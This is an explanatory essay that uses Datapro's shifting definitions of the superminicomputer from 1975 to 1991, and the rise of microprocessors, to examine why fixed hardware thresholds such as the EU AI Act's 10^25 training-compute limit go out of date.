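# Why Hardware Thresholds Go Out of Date: The Superminicomputer and AI Training-Compute Limits

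## What a threshold measures and how it can stop working

A threshold is a stated value above which a rule applies or a label attaches. The US government, for example, requires reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Computer manufacturers and trade analysts have used thresholds to sort machines into product classes, which are groups that firms sell and buyers compare together. Governments have used them to decide which computers may be exported and, more recently, which AI models create extra legal duties for their developers.

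Between 1975 and 1991, the computer trade defined, disputed and then gave up a class called the superminicomputer, as cheaper machines built around single chips came to match it. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) arithmetic operations to train it, and critics already call that figure out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the European Commission had not committed to one. How well the superminicomputer's history applies to the AI threshold depends on what each threshold measures and how it stops working.

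### Why rule-makers use proxies

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. Lawmakers who set a driving age want responsible drivers, but they use age because a clerk can check it far more easily than responsibility. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, used the driving age to illustrate his account of rules as generalizations that people follow even in cases they fit badly. He also imagined two police officers, one ordered to ticket everyone who drives faster than fifty-five miles per hour and the other ordered to "ensure safe driving". The looser order would let a wise officer get every case right, but it would also give her much more power, and drivers would have to guess how she would use it.

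Rule-makers could write the goal itself into the law, but they have to balance accuracy against clarity. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) discusses this using a stock example from legal theory, the rule "no vehicles in the park". A council that wanted quiet could prohibit disturbing noise instead. But rule-makers usually want a rule that people can understand from its text and that officials can apply without much expertise. They also have to compromise with one another, and most rules serve several goals at once (quiet, clean air, the council's own re-election), so a rule that fits one goal perfectly may fit another worse.

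*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls the number of operations used in training an "imperfect proxy" for risk but defends its use. A developer can estimate the number before training starts. It costs little to calculate, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the computers, can check it without learning trade secrets. Tests of what a finished model can do would track risk better, but they are harder to carry out and come too late to decide which models need initial scrutiny.

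The US cash-reporting rule shows what can happen when nobody updates a proxy. Since 1972 the Treasury has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, on the theory that large cash movements can help investigators find crime. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, the Treasury has never adjusted the figure for inflation. An adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023, so banks now report much smaller transactions, in real terms, than the rule originally covered.

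The number of reports rose by about 62 percent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023. GAO said that inflation "may have contributed" to the increase, but Congress and the Treasury also extended the rule to more kinds of business over the decades. If the limit had been adjusted for inflation, banks and other institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. In 2023, law enforcement agencies looked at less than 3 percent of the reports from the preceding ten years. Many agencies told the auditors in an earlier study that they value the reports, but these figures suggest that a payment just over the limit is now weak evidence of anything.

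In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher limits and might also consider how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A higher limit would restore the old line. Considering the length of the relationship would instead add a second criterion to the dollar amount.

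### Classes, speeds and totals

A cash threshold has one obvious unit, but a computing threshold may be based on the kind of machine, its speed, or the amount of computation a job takes.

A mainframe is a large, expensive computer that an institution such as a bank or a government department runs for many users at once. A minicomputer, a type that spread from the mid-1960s, was much smaller and cheaper, often no bigger than a cabinet or two, so a laboratory or a single department could buy its own. A microprocessor is a central processor on a single chip. Word length is the number of bits (binary digits, each a 0 or a 1) that a computer handles as one unit. By the early 1970s most minicomputers had 16-bit words, while mainframes almost always had words of 32 bits or more. The superminicomputer, or supermini, was a minicomputer of the mid-1970s to late 1980s, usually with 32-bit words and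 more powerful than the 16-bit kind. The boundaries of such a class are blurred from the start, because price, size, word length, speed and the maker's advertising can all affect whether a machine belongs, and no official body has to rule on doubtful cases.

A machine's speed is a single number, often given in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations on decimal-point numbers per second. Because speed is a property of the machine, an official can read it off a specification sheet before anyone turns the machine on. Export-control law, which governs what firms may sell abroad, has relied on measures of this kind since the 1980s.

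A total is a property of a job. FLOP without the "per second" is simply a count of operations, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The two quantities are related as speed and distance are for a car:

total operations = operations per second × seconds × number of machines

Heim and Koessler give an example. Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform 312 trillion operations a second of the type common in training, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week (604,800 seconds). A developer would need about 53,000 A100s to reach 10^25 operations in a week.

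Round figures make the difference between speed and total computation easier to see. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s needs 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such machines sharing the work need about 12 days. These times assume that every machine runs continuously at its full rated speed, which real training does not achieve, so actual runs take longer. Each of the ten thousand machines is only as fast as the single one, so an official who checked them individually against a speed limit would get the same result for each. Checking only the total would not distinguish a developer who used ten thousand machines for 12 days from one who used a thousand for just under four months.

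Better hardware can push machines past a speed threshold directly, but it affects a threshold on total training operations only through developers' budgets and ambitions. A new chip that runs ten times as fast as its predecessor may exceed a speed limit on the day it goes on sale. Using that chip for a given training run doesn't change the number of operations in the run. It shortens the run and probably makes it cheaper, so over time more developers can afford to reach the operations threshold.

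The abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOPS with a capital S often means "per second", while FLOPs with a lowercase s is often just a plural. An appendix to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as measured in operations per second, but its examples, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, are all totals. A speed of 10^26 operations per second would require a hundred billion of the machines in the example above. Some laws use both measures. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the government has since revoked, required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, for computing clusters above a certain capacity in operations per second.

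### Four ways of going out of date

People say that a threshold is "outdated" when quite different things have gone wrong with it. Four deserve separate names.

Definition drift happens when the criteria for belonging to a class change but its name stays the same. In 1970 *The New York Times* described a minicomputer as a machine that cost less than $25,000 and had at least four thousand words of memory. After microprocessors led to a still smaller kind of computer, the microcomputer, the word "minicomputer" came to mean any machine between a microcomputer and a mainframe.

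Rising coverage means that more and more cases exceed a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 AI models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, and its median projection is 165 by the end of 2028.

A weakening proxy is a measured quantity that is becoming a less reliable guide to what the rule-maker cares about. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that, once in use, makes many attempts at each question. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

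Metric failure occurs when a measurement no longer ranks cases sensibly or when people cannot make it consistently. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They would have counted only the main training run, while the preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes later fine-tuning (further training to adjust a finished model) and the production of artificial training data. Two careful people could therefore arrive at different totals for the same model. Heim and Koessler thought the difference was small at the time, because fine-tuning usually added only around 1 percent.

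Evidence that a threshold is failing in one of these ways is not evidence that it is failing in another. If every model above 10^25 operations carries the danger that legislators had in mind, a rise from 23 models to 165 means that there are more dangerous models, and the regulator needs more staff, not a new threshold. Conversely, the number of models above a threshold might hold steady for years while the threshold loses its connection with risk. Drift mainly affects classes, because a figure in a statute stays the same until someone amends it, although officials may change what they count towards it.

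People also adapt to a threshold once they know where it is. Bank customers learned to split large deposits into smaller ones, and in 1987 the Treasury responded by requiring banks to add together related transactions from the same day. Bennett Moses includes this kind of adaptation among three ways technology makes rules obsolete, since an invention can change how hard a rule is to break or enforce. Her example is the radar detector that warns a speeding driver. The other two ways are that new conduct replaces the conduct the rule covered, and that the facts that justified the rule stop being true. Replacement leaves the old rule unused, which is a problem if the new conduct causes the same harm but falls outside the rule's wording.

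### Catching too much and catching too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. Most rules are both. Bennett Moses imagines "bubble cars" that make no noise, give off no fumes and bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit. The park rule would needlessly keep them out, and it might well let in noisy "hover cars" that fly above the grass. She distinguishes a poor fit that exists when a rule is drafted from one that a later invention creates. Lawmakers often accept the first kind deliberately to get a clear rule. Nobody chose the second kind, and the drafters might have written something else had they foreseen the invention. The same distinction applies to any old threshold, so the fact that everyone knew the number was rough when they picked it is a weak defence of keeping it.

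The two errors call for different remedies, partly because correcting one takes more authority than correcting the other. If a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed", Schauer observes, letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest step, but extending the sign to bears and pigs asserts more power over people who had read it and thought it didn't apply to them. He adds that this rests on a view about which official mistakes are worse, and that a legislature may have left something out on purpose. Still, the asymmetry applies fairly well to thresholds. A regulator with some discretion can excuse a harmless case above the line, but can reach a dangerous case below it only if the law has already granted that power.

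Raising a threshold exempts more harmless cases but also some dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a training-compute threshold in either direction, which can all apply in the same year. Regulators might lower it if developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations. They might raise it if experience shows that models at a given level pose little risk, or if the rule begins to burden small firms.

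Sometimes no threshold can separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. If a harmless model A took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and a dangerous model B took 5 × 10^24, a threshold of 10^25 would cover A and miss B. Any threshold low enough to cover B would also cover A. The cash limit had less of this problem, because inflation changes the value of every dollar but leaves the larger payment larger, so a new figure would repair much of the damage. When a measure ranks cases in the wrong order, a regulator needs a second test.

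How serious an error is depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as an initial filter. Crossing one should lead to notification and testing, and any more drastic requirements should depend on the test results. Under that design, a developer whose harmless model is above the threshold has to spend some money and do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because no one runs the tests that would have revealed the danger.

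## How the superminicomputer was defined from 1975 to 1991

The superminicomputer had no legal definition, and buyers learned what the word meant from advertisements, trade magazines and printed guides. The most useful record is a series of surveys from Datapro Research, a New Jersey company that sold reference reports to people choosing computers. Each survey opened with a definition, followed by charts comparing the machines that Datapro thought belonged. Datapro changed the definition in each of six of its surveys from May 1981 to January 1988. It also admitted or rejected some machines for reasons that weren't in its list of tests.

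### The first machines

In *All About Superminis* (1981), Datapro credited two companies with starting the market. Systems Engineering Laboratories (SEL) introduced its 32 Series in January 1975, and Interdata, by then part of the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer, announced the 8/32 two months later. According to Datapro, these were the first machines on sale to combine true 32-bit processing with a minicomputer's design, small size and low price. IBM's System/360 and System/370 mainframes and two machines that SEL sold in the late 1960s already had 32-bit words, but nobody would have called them minicomputers.

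Interdata had already said much the same about an earlier machine. Its sales brochure *Model 7/32 Processor* (1973) offered "a true 32 bit computer for a true minicomputer price", which meant under $10,000 for a processor with 32 kilobytes of memory. The 7/32 calculated in 32 bits, and its registers, which hold the numbers a processor is working on, were 32 bits wide. But its main memory had a 16-bit word, so the machine had to read memory twice to fetch one 32-bit number.

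Datapro put Interdata's earlier machines in a separate group, which had many features of 32-bit computers but lacked a 32-bit path to memory. The first supermini was therefore Interdata's in 1973 if the criterion is register width, or SEL's in January 1975 if it is the path to memory. Interdata's next model, the 8/32, added the 32-bit path, and Interdata (1977) put a full 32-bit design, including the paths to memory, first in its list of the machine's features.

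Sales rose sharply after October 1977, when Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) announced the VAX-11/780. DEC had roughly 40 percent of the minicomputer market, by Datapro's estimate in *All About Minicomputers* (1978), so other makers could hardly ignore the announcement. Prime Computer and Wang followed in 1979, Data General in April 1980 and Honeywell that December. Even so, the research firm MSRA estimated that 32-bit machines brought in only about 8 percent of minicomputer revenue in 1980, or about $600 million.

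The longer word appealed to customers largely because it could hold a longer memory address. A computer finds each item in memory by a number, its address, and 16 bits can express only 65,536 different numbers. An instruction usually had fewer than 16 bits available for the address. Datapro gave the example of a 16-bit instruction that uses 6 bits to specify the operation and 2 to specify how to interpret the address, which leaves 8 bits for the address itself, enough for 256 locations.

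Some designers worked around the limit by letting a program switch between blocks of memory, but as Interdata pointed out, the program could still reach only 64 kilobytes at a time, and the switching took a lot of extra software. A 32-bit address can take about 4.29 billion values. In 1975, word length was therefore a good proxy for the ability to run large programs on large amounts of data, which buyers needed, and word length was easy to find on a specification sheet.

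### The name

Superminicomputers seem to have existed before the word did. In 1977 Interdata called its 8/32 "medium-scale", and in February of that year Douglas Theis wrote about "the midicomputer" in the trade magazine *Datamation*. By July 1978 "supermini" was common enough for Malcolm Stiefel to examine the term in the magazine *Mini-Micro Systems*, under the title "Superminis: What's In The Name?"

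Two well-known complaints about the term, that it was "frivolous" and that classifying computers was a "black art", come from Stiefel's article. Stiefel wrote that it was tempting to dismiss the word as a frivolous pun from the advertising business, and granted that this reaction had some merit, since marketing people had obviously coined it to describe a class of machines "without being too specific". Quoting "frivolous" alone makes it sound like his own verdict. His other remark, that sorting computers into kinds was "more of a black art than a science", was about computers generally, and would be as true of minicomputers or mainframes as of superminis.

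James Connolly wrote in *Computerworld* in September 1985 that no one could say with certainty who coined the word "supermini" or which machines that person had in mind. He thought a consensus was forming that a supermini was just a high-end minicomputer.

DEC had reached much the same position six years earlier. In the trade magazine Digital Design (1979), Larry Wade of DEC argued that the new machines were neither an unprecedented innovation nor a marketing ploy. He traced DEC's machines from its early small computers through the 16-bit PDP-11 line to the VAX, and argued that each model extended the one before. A geneticist, he wrote, learns more from bloodlines than from comparing animals of the current generation. This argument suited DEC, whose customers had years of PDP-11 programs to protect, but the VAX did not fit this account perfectly. Because of its 32-bit word, Wade called it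 "a close cousin" of the PDP-11 family and "not a direct lineal descendant".

The term "minicomputer" was no clearer. *Minicomputers* (Lewis, 1976), a report from the US National Bureau of Standards, opens by stating that people defined minicomputers "in dozens of ways", including by word length, memory size, speed, cost and use. Lewis defined the term to include every computer with limited resources, and emphasized an attitude to design, a preference for simple machines dedicated to one purpose. Buyers could not have checked this against a specification sheet, and Datapro needed a definition they could check.

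### Six definitions

Datapro used the title *All About Superminis* in 1981, September 1983 and April 1984, and *All About Supermini Systems* in July 1985, September 1986 and January 1988. The table gives the tests roughly as Datapro listed them, and the number of machines and vendors in the charts. A megabyte (MB) is a million bytes and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion. A byte is eight bits, enough for one letter of text. "Architecture" means the set of instructions and registers that programs depend on.

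| Survey | Word length | Main memory | Price | Other tests | Machines (vendors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | More than 16 bits | 1 MB or more | About $30,000 to $150,000 for processor and minimum memory | Architecture extends that of the vendor's smaller minicomputers | 30 (13) |
| September 1983 | More than 16 bits | 1 MB or more | About $20,000 to $150,000 for processor and minimum memory | Same as 1981 | Over 55 (19) |
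| April 1984 | At least 32 bits | 16 MB or less | About $100,000 and up for a basic configuration | None | Over 60 (22) |
| July 1985 | At least 32 bits | 32 MB or less, with a few exceptions | About $100,000 and up for a basic configuration | Data moves from disk or similar storage into memory at least 32 bits at a time | 73 (24) |
| September 1986 | At least 32 bits | 1 to 32 MB, with some exceptions | About $100,000 and up for a basic configuration; $50,000 to $100,000 for small office models | 32-bit path between processor and memory; 16 to 256 workstations | 110 (29) |
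| January 1988 | At least 32 bits | 4 to 128 MB | From about $500,000 for a base configuration to $1,000,000 fully configured | 32-bit path between processor and memory; 16 to 512 users; 2 to 100 GB of disk storage; "family history" | 125 (32) |

The first two bands in the price column cover a processor with as little memory as the maker would sell. From 1984, Datapro's figures cover a working system with disk drives and other attached equipment, which cost far more. The bands for 1981 ($30,000 to $150,000) and 1988 ($500,000 to $1,000,000) are therefore not directly comparable.

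In April 1984 Datapro put the bottom of the range at about $20,000 for the processor and base memory, or about $100,000 for a basic configured system. The apparent rise from $20,000 in 1983 to $100,000 in 1984 therefore came only from pricing a configured system instead of the processor and base memory. If the same five-to-one ratio held across the range, and it surely held only roughly, the 1981 range would correspond to configured systems of about $150,000 to $750,000. The top of the 1988 range is then not very far above the top of the 1981 range, especially since the 1988 figure is for a fully equipped machine.

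The bottom of Datapro's price range did rise, from about $100,000 for a basic configuration (or $50,000 for an office model) in September 1986 to about $500,000 in January 1988. The figures are comparable because both are for configured systems. Datapro gave no reason for the change where it set out the definition. It reported in the same 1988 survey that makers at the low end had to offer more performance at stable or falling prices, so rising computer prices don't explain the change. Datapro probably raised the minimum to keep superminis separate from "supermicros", multiuser computers built around microprocessors, which it described as costing significantly less.

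Between 1981 and 1984, Datapro's memory limit for superminis changed from a minimum of 1 MB to a maximum of 16 MB. Datapro was now using memory to distinguish superminis from mainframes rather than from ordinary minicomputers. It didn't apply the maximum strictly. The 1985 survey set a limit of 32 MB but included a picture of the Elxsi System 6400, which could hold 192 MB. By 1988 the definition had both a minimum and a maximum, and the maximum was four times what it had been in 1986.

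Speed was never one of the listed tests, although the charts had a column for it in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In 1985 Datapro put the smallest superminis at about 0.5 MIPS and said some could reach 5 (a few makers claimed 8 or 10). In 1986 some exceeded 10. In 1988 the ratings ran from 0.5 to 200, so the highest was 400 times the lowest. Makers supplied these ratings, and Datapro warned that they had some validity only within one product family, so the true spread in speed may have been smaller. Even if it was much smaller, a buyer could infer very little about a machine's speed from the label "supermini."

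### The hard cases

In 1981 Datapro called Harris Corporation, which sold computers with 24-bit and 48-bit words, "the one significant holdout against the 32-bit tide". Datapro had already remarked that "superminis" and "32-bit minicomputers" were virtually synonyms, but it defined superminis as having words of more than 16 bits so that its charts would be complete and include Harris. In 1983 the same definition covered two 20-bit machines from a newcomer, BBN Computer Corporation. In 1984 Datapro raised the threshold to at least 32 bits, which excluded 20-bit and 24-bit machines but still included Harris's 48-bit ones. Datapro reported in 1986 that all current superminis had words of at least 32 bits, which had been true by definition since 1984.

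The line at 16 bits excluded some powerful machines. In 1981, Datapro left out the most powerful models of Hewlett-Packard's HP 3000, a 16-bit business computer, even though it admitted they were in the same class as some superminis for price and performance. It also left out the best 16-bit machines from DEC and others. Wade's examples of superminis in Digital Design, however, were the VAX and the PDP-11/70. The PDP-11/70 had a 16-bit word, but it could hold 4 MB of memory and used 32-bit paths for its fastest data transfers. Hewlett-Packard later designed a new processor for the HP 3000 line, and in 1986 Datapro pictured the HP 3000 Series 930 as a supermini.

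IBM's case had more to do with who made the machine. In 1981 and 1983, Datapro left out 32-bit computers from established mainframe manufacturers, including IBM's 4300 series, although it said many superminis far outperformed the smallest 4300 and some cost more. But it included a computer from a small company called Formation that ran IBM's System/370 instruction set. This machine copied another company's mainframes, so it can hardly have met the requirement that a supermini extend its vendor's own smaller minicomputers. Datapro said the Formation machine's architecture, performance and price put it in the same class as the other superminis.

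In September 1983 IBM announced two new models, the 4361 and 4381, and adopted the word "supermini" for them. Datapro included the 4300 series in its next survey, though it noted that many people still regarded the machines as mainframes. Its reasons included IBM's own use of the word and the machines' supermini features, such as a maximum memory of 16 MB. That memory limit was new to the definition in the same survey, so Datapro may have added it with these machines in mind. In 1985 IBM held about 42 percent of superminicomputer sales and DEC about 28 percent, but IBM's lead depended largely on counting the 4300s.

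At the other end of the class, Datapro excluded supermicros (computers built around microprocessors) in 1984, either because they weren't 32-bit machines throughout or because they were too cheap. It made an exception for DEC's MicroVAX I, the newest and smallest member of the VAX family. Descent from the VAX seems to be the only reason for the exception, although Datapro had just dropped descent from its list of tests.

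Datapro gave a technical reason for the exclusion in its 1985 survey. Chips that any manufacturer could buy, such as Motorola's 68000, handled 32-bit words internally but exchanged data with the rest of the computer 16 bits at a time. Datapro accepted AT&T's 3B5, which also ran on a microprocessor, because AT&T had designed its own chip with a full 32-bit connection. Datapro recognized that this test wouldn't last, and predicted that machines with "supermini-like architectures" would follow once full 32-bit chips such as Motorola's 68020 became easy to get. In 1986 it replaced the test with one that the new chips could pass.

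Datapro classified two machines by their product lines rather than their specifications. Plexus Computers' P/75 met the numerical criteria for a supermini. It had a 68020 chip, took between 1 and 16 MB of memory and supported 80 workstations, a word Datapro used for terminals and almost anything else that exchanged data with the computer. The basic processor cost $36,000, which Datapro considered well within the range for a small supermini. Datapro excluded the P/75 anyway, because Plexus sold it as a supermicro and it was compatible with the company's smaller supermicros. DEC's VAX 8650 could hold 68 MB of memory and support 512 terminals, about twice the listed maximum for a supermini in each case. Datapro still included it, because it had the VAX architecture and ran the same operating system as the other VAXes.

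By 1988, word length was no longer enough to classify a machine as a superminicomputer, since a 32-bit machine might be barely more than a microcomputer or close to a supercomputer. Datapro gave the example of the HS4000, from an Austin company called CSI. It contained 64 Intel 80386 chips, the type found in the more powerful personal computers of the day, so by construction it was a supermicro. But CSI said that it supported up to 1,000 users and ran at over 250 MIPS, which was faster than the highest rating in Datapro's survey. In the notes to the charts, Datapro wrote that word length had "lost much of its significance". It relied instead on judgments about a machine's "family history", what it could do, what people used it for, and which other machines its maker considered the competition.

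### Drift and editing

Some of these changes are definition drift, and others reflect only how Datapro edited its reports. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the machines counted as superminicomputers, or the way makers used the word, changed along with the wording.

The test of descent fails this check. Datapro's wording of the test changed more than its decisions did. The test is in the list for 1981 and 1983, missing from 1984, and back in 1988 as "family history". Yet Datapro included the MicroVAX I in 1984 because of its family connections, and in 1986 it excluded the P/75 and kept the VAX 8650 on the same grounds. Before 1984, it had waived the written rule for Formation. The switch from processor prices to system prices was also an editorial change, as the two figures given in 1984 show.

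Editing could also hide change. Much of the 1983 survey repeats the 1981 text word for word, including a statement that superminis were available from "more than a dozen suppliers", although the number in the charts had risen from 13 to 19. The manufacturer Gould had taken over SEL in the meantime, so Datapro replaced SEL's name with Gould's, and one sentence now credited Gould with computers that SEL had sold in the late 1960s. Because so much of the text was reused, the nearly unchanged definition is weak evidence that opinion in the trade stayed the same over those two years.

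The admission of IBM's 4300 series was a real change in the word's meaning, since Datapro and IBM had both previously kept those machines separate from superminis. IBM's announcement came first, and Datapro had no part in it. The change in what superminis were made of went deeper. In 1985 Datapro still described the class as generally consisting of machines with proprietary processors, which their makers had designed themselves from many separate components. In 1988 it added the processor's manufacturer and model to its charts because many superminis now contained several Intel or Motorola microprocessors. A term that had meant an enlarged minicomputer now also covered machines built from chips that anyone could buy.

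The growth in memory was predictable, since memory got cheaper every year and a fixed limit would soon have excluded most new models. The $500,000 starting price of 1988 is harder to explain, and could be either a real attempt to redefine the class or a careless figure. It seems high for a survey whose slowest machine ran at 0.5 MIPS, about the speed of the smallest superminis in 1986, when an office model could cost $50,000.

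The number of listed machines rose from 30 to 125, partly because more makers were bringing out more models and partly because Datapro changed its definition for each count. The largest single increase, from 73 machines to 110, came with the 1986 survey, the first to include systems with general-purpose 32-bit microprocessors. Smaller choices also affected the totals. In 1984 Datapro listed two configurations of one Tandem computer as separate systems, and in later surveys it left out companies that hadn't answered its repeated requests for information. The counts show that the label was spreading, but not how many of the 1988 machines would have met the 1981 definition.

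### The midrange in 1991

Datapro's *Minicomputers* (June 1991) defines a broader category, the "midrange", which covers everything between microcomputers and mainframes. A midrange system had a 16-bit or 32-bit word, supported between 100 and 600 users, ran at 3 to 60 MIPS and had up to 512 MB of memory. The 16-bit machines that Datapro had left out of every supermini survey were again in the same category as their 32-bit rivals. The speed range for the whole midrange was narrower than the one Datapro had printed for superminis alone three years earlier. Computers hadn't become slower, so the figures must depend a good deal on who compiled each report.

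Datapro wrote that advances in technology had "blurred the lines between computer categories", and that a machine once sold as a mainframe might now be considered a large minicomputer. It placed "open" minicomputers, "proprietary" minicomputers, superminicomputers, supermicros, workstations and servers between mainframes and microcomputers, but conceded that the distinctions were sometimes hard to find. It classified systems by target market, usage, product history, competitors and architecture, and a manufacturer could have disputed its judgment on any of these.

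There was still one numerical test for a superminicomputer. Datapro wrote that a typical minicomputer took between 100 and 500 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to complete an instruction, and a typical supermini less than 100. A few pages later it described the Motorola 68040, a single chip launched in January 1990 that ran at 20 MIPS. That works out at an average of 50 nanoseconds per instruction.

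## How microprocessors caught up with the superminicomputer

Datapro kept revising its definition mainly because chipmakers were learning to put a whole 32-bit processor on one chip. A company that wanted to sell a supermini in the 1970s had to design its own processor, but by the late 1980s it could buy one.

### From boards of chips to a single chip

DEC built the VAX-11/780's processor from TTL (transistor-transistor logic) chips. Each chip held a few circuits that did something simple, such as adding a few bits or storing them briefly. Engineers mounted the chips on circuit boards and connected the boards in a cabinet. To make faster machines, manufacturers turned to ECL (emitter-coupled logic), which switches faster than TTL but uses more power and gives off more heat. DEC announced the first ECL VAX, the 8600, in October 1984, according to its *DIGITAL Computing Timeline*.

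In *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (McCalpin, 1989), an online discussion among computer users and engineers, Donald Lindsay of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that a big processor had once taken about 10,000 chips and now took about 100. He expected the number to fall to about ten, because shorter paths make a processor faster. Signals take longer to travel between chips than within one, and every chip adds to the cost of assembly, power and cooling. A processor on a single chip avoids most of these delays and costs. The chipmaker can also sell the same design to dozens of computer companies, so no one company has to bear the whole cost of developing it.

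The industry knew these chips were coming. IDC's *Low End 32 Bit Systems* (1983), a study that the market research firm International Data Corporation prepared for DEC, listed National Semiconductor's 32032 as due in late 1983, a full 32-bit chip from Motorola by early 1984, and one from Intel by that autumn. These dates proved optimistic. In July 1985 Datapro was still waiting for the 32032 and Motorola's 68020 to become easy to buy, and Intel did not announce its 80386 until that October.

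DEC designed its own chip, the MicroVAX 78032. Beane (1986) explained in the *Editor's Introduction* to an issue of DEC's technical journal that it implemented the VAX architecture on a single chip. A second chip, the 78132, handled fast floating-point arithmetic, and one circuit board held both chips and a megabyte of memory. Each chip used about 2.5 watts, according to *MicroVAX II (1985)*.

Reduced-instruction-set computing, or RISC, made processors faster again. The VAX had a large set of instructions, some very elaborate. A RISC designer builds only the simplest and most common instructions into the hardware and leaves the rest to software, so the processor needs less circuitry and can finish most instructions in one short step. Supermini makers used RISC too. Datapro's *All About Supermini Systems* for January 1988 reported that Pyramid Technology's RISC machines offered up to three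 times the performance of comparable VAX systems at about half the price. It also warned that a fast processor helped little if the disks could not supply data quickly enough.

### Price and performance

The industry usually measured a computer's speed as a multiple of the VAX-11/780's, which was rated at one MIPS. In *Digital Equipment Plans to Introduce Fastest Superminicomputer in Its Class*, Bulkeley (1986) reported DEC's statement that the new VAX 8800 was about 12 times as fast as the 780 and converted that directly into 12 MIPS. This measure was only approximate. DEC said the VAX 8600 was up to 4.2 times as fast as the 780, while Datapro's *DEC VAX Systems* (1985) rated it at 4.45 MIPS.

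DEC claimed that the MicroVAX II, which was built around the 78032, delivered 70 to 110 percent of the 780's performance depending on the job, and 90 percent on average, according to *DEC MicroVAX* (1987). Its base price was about $20,000, less than a fifth of the 780's, according to a May 1985 *New York Times* article reproduced in *New Machine, New Strategy* (2021).

DEC had sold a small, cheap VAX before, the VAX-11/730, which came out in 1982. The evidence on its price is weak because it comes from a post in *price of vax 730 with vms*, a hobbyist forum discussion. According to the post, DEC planned for the 730 to have a quarter of the 780's performance at a quarter of the price, starting at $28,000. The last column of the table divides each price by speed.

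| Machine | Introduced | Speed (VAX-11/780 = 1) | Base price | Price per unit of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 | October 1977 | 1 | Over $100,000 (in 1985) | Over $100,000 | *New Machine, New Strategy* |
| VAX-11/730 | 1982 | About 0.25 (planned) | $28,000 (planned) | About $112,000 | *price of vax 730 with vms* |
| MicroVAX II | May 1985 | 0.7 to 1.1, average 0.9 | About $20,000 | About $22,000 | *New Machine, New Strategy*; *DEC MicroVAX* |
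| VAX 8800 | January 1986 | About 12 | About $650,000 | About $54,000 | Bulkeley |

Base prices cover different amounts of equipment, so only the large differences in the last column are informative. The 730 was a smaller VAX at a proportionally lower price. The MicroVAX II cut the price of a given amount of processing by about four-fifths. DEC's big machines were improving too, but the 8800 still cost well over twice as much per unit of speed as the MicroVAX II had eight months earlier.

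Microprocessors later matched the larger machines too. By 1990 the Motorola 68040 was rated at 20 MIPS, compared with 12 MIPS for the VAX 8800.

### Why the class would not hold still

If performance per dollar rises fivefold, a machine of a given speed costs a fifth as much, and the same money buys five times the speed. Anyone defining a class of computers can then hold either speed or price constant, but not both.

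A buyer in 1986 who defined a supermini as a machine roughly as fast as the VAX-11/780 would have had to include the $20,000 MicroVAX II. A few years later, the same definition would have covered ordinary personal computers. A rule of thumb quoted on the hobbyists' forum puts a 33-megahertz 80386 at about four times the speed of the 780. A minimum price of $100,000 would have excluded all of these machines, but a class that began with a one-MIPS machine would eventually have included a 12-MIPS one, and its members would have had little in common except price.

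Manufacturers preferred to hold prices steady. IDC found that almost all the vendors it interviewed in 1983 regarded straight price-cutting as suicidal, and that the traditional minicomputer makers planned to keep their price bands and offer more for the money. They largely kept to this plan. *Mid-Range Computer Market*, an internal DEC study (Buchanan, 1989), cited a forecast by the research firm Dataquest for systems costing between $250,000 and $1.5 million, a group that included superminis. Dataquest expected their average price to fall only from $575,000 in 1988 to $521,500 in 1992, or 2.4 percent a year.

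Gordon Bell, who led the team that conceived the VAX, later made price the basis of a general theory of computer classes. In *Bell’s Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (2008), he defined a class as a set of computers in a particular price range, with its own programming environment, network and way of communicating with users. Makers of an established class use each new generation of technology to raise performance at about the same price. Others use the same technology to build the smallest useful computer they can, which produces a new, cheaper class about once a decade. A third group builds the most powerful machine possible at almost any cost.

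According to Bell, a cheaper class of computer can eventually replace a more expensive one because any computer, given enough memory and the right connections, can be programmed to do another's job. Cheaper machines also sell in larger numbers, and Bell estimated that a product's unit cost falls by 10 to 15 percent each time the total number made doubles. A thousandfold increase in that total is about ten doublings, which would cut the unit cost to between 20 and 35 percent of its starting level. In Bell's account, computers that combined several microprocessors had displaced traditional minicomputers by about 1990 and mainframes by about 1995.

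Bell published this theory long after the events, so the fact that it fits the supermini is not much of a test.

### Two warnings

Bell's warning of October 1984 is more impressive, because the supermini business was then growing quickly. He argued that mass-produced 32-bit microprocessors matched the performance of processors made from TTL chips at a small fraction of the cost. Mainframe companies had been unable to respond to the minicomputer, and he thought minicomputer companies would have the same difficulty with the micro, because they had many existing customers to support, proprietary standards and big organizations. By his figures, microprocessor-based systems already sold for $500 to $500,000, covering the whole range of minicomputer prices ($20,000 to $500,000).

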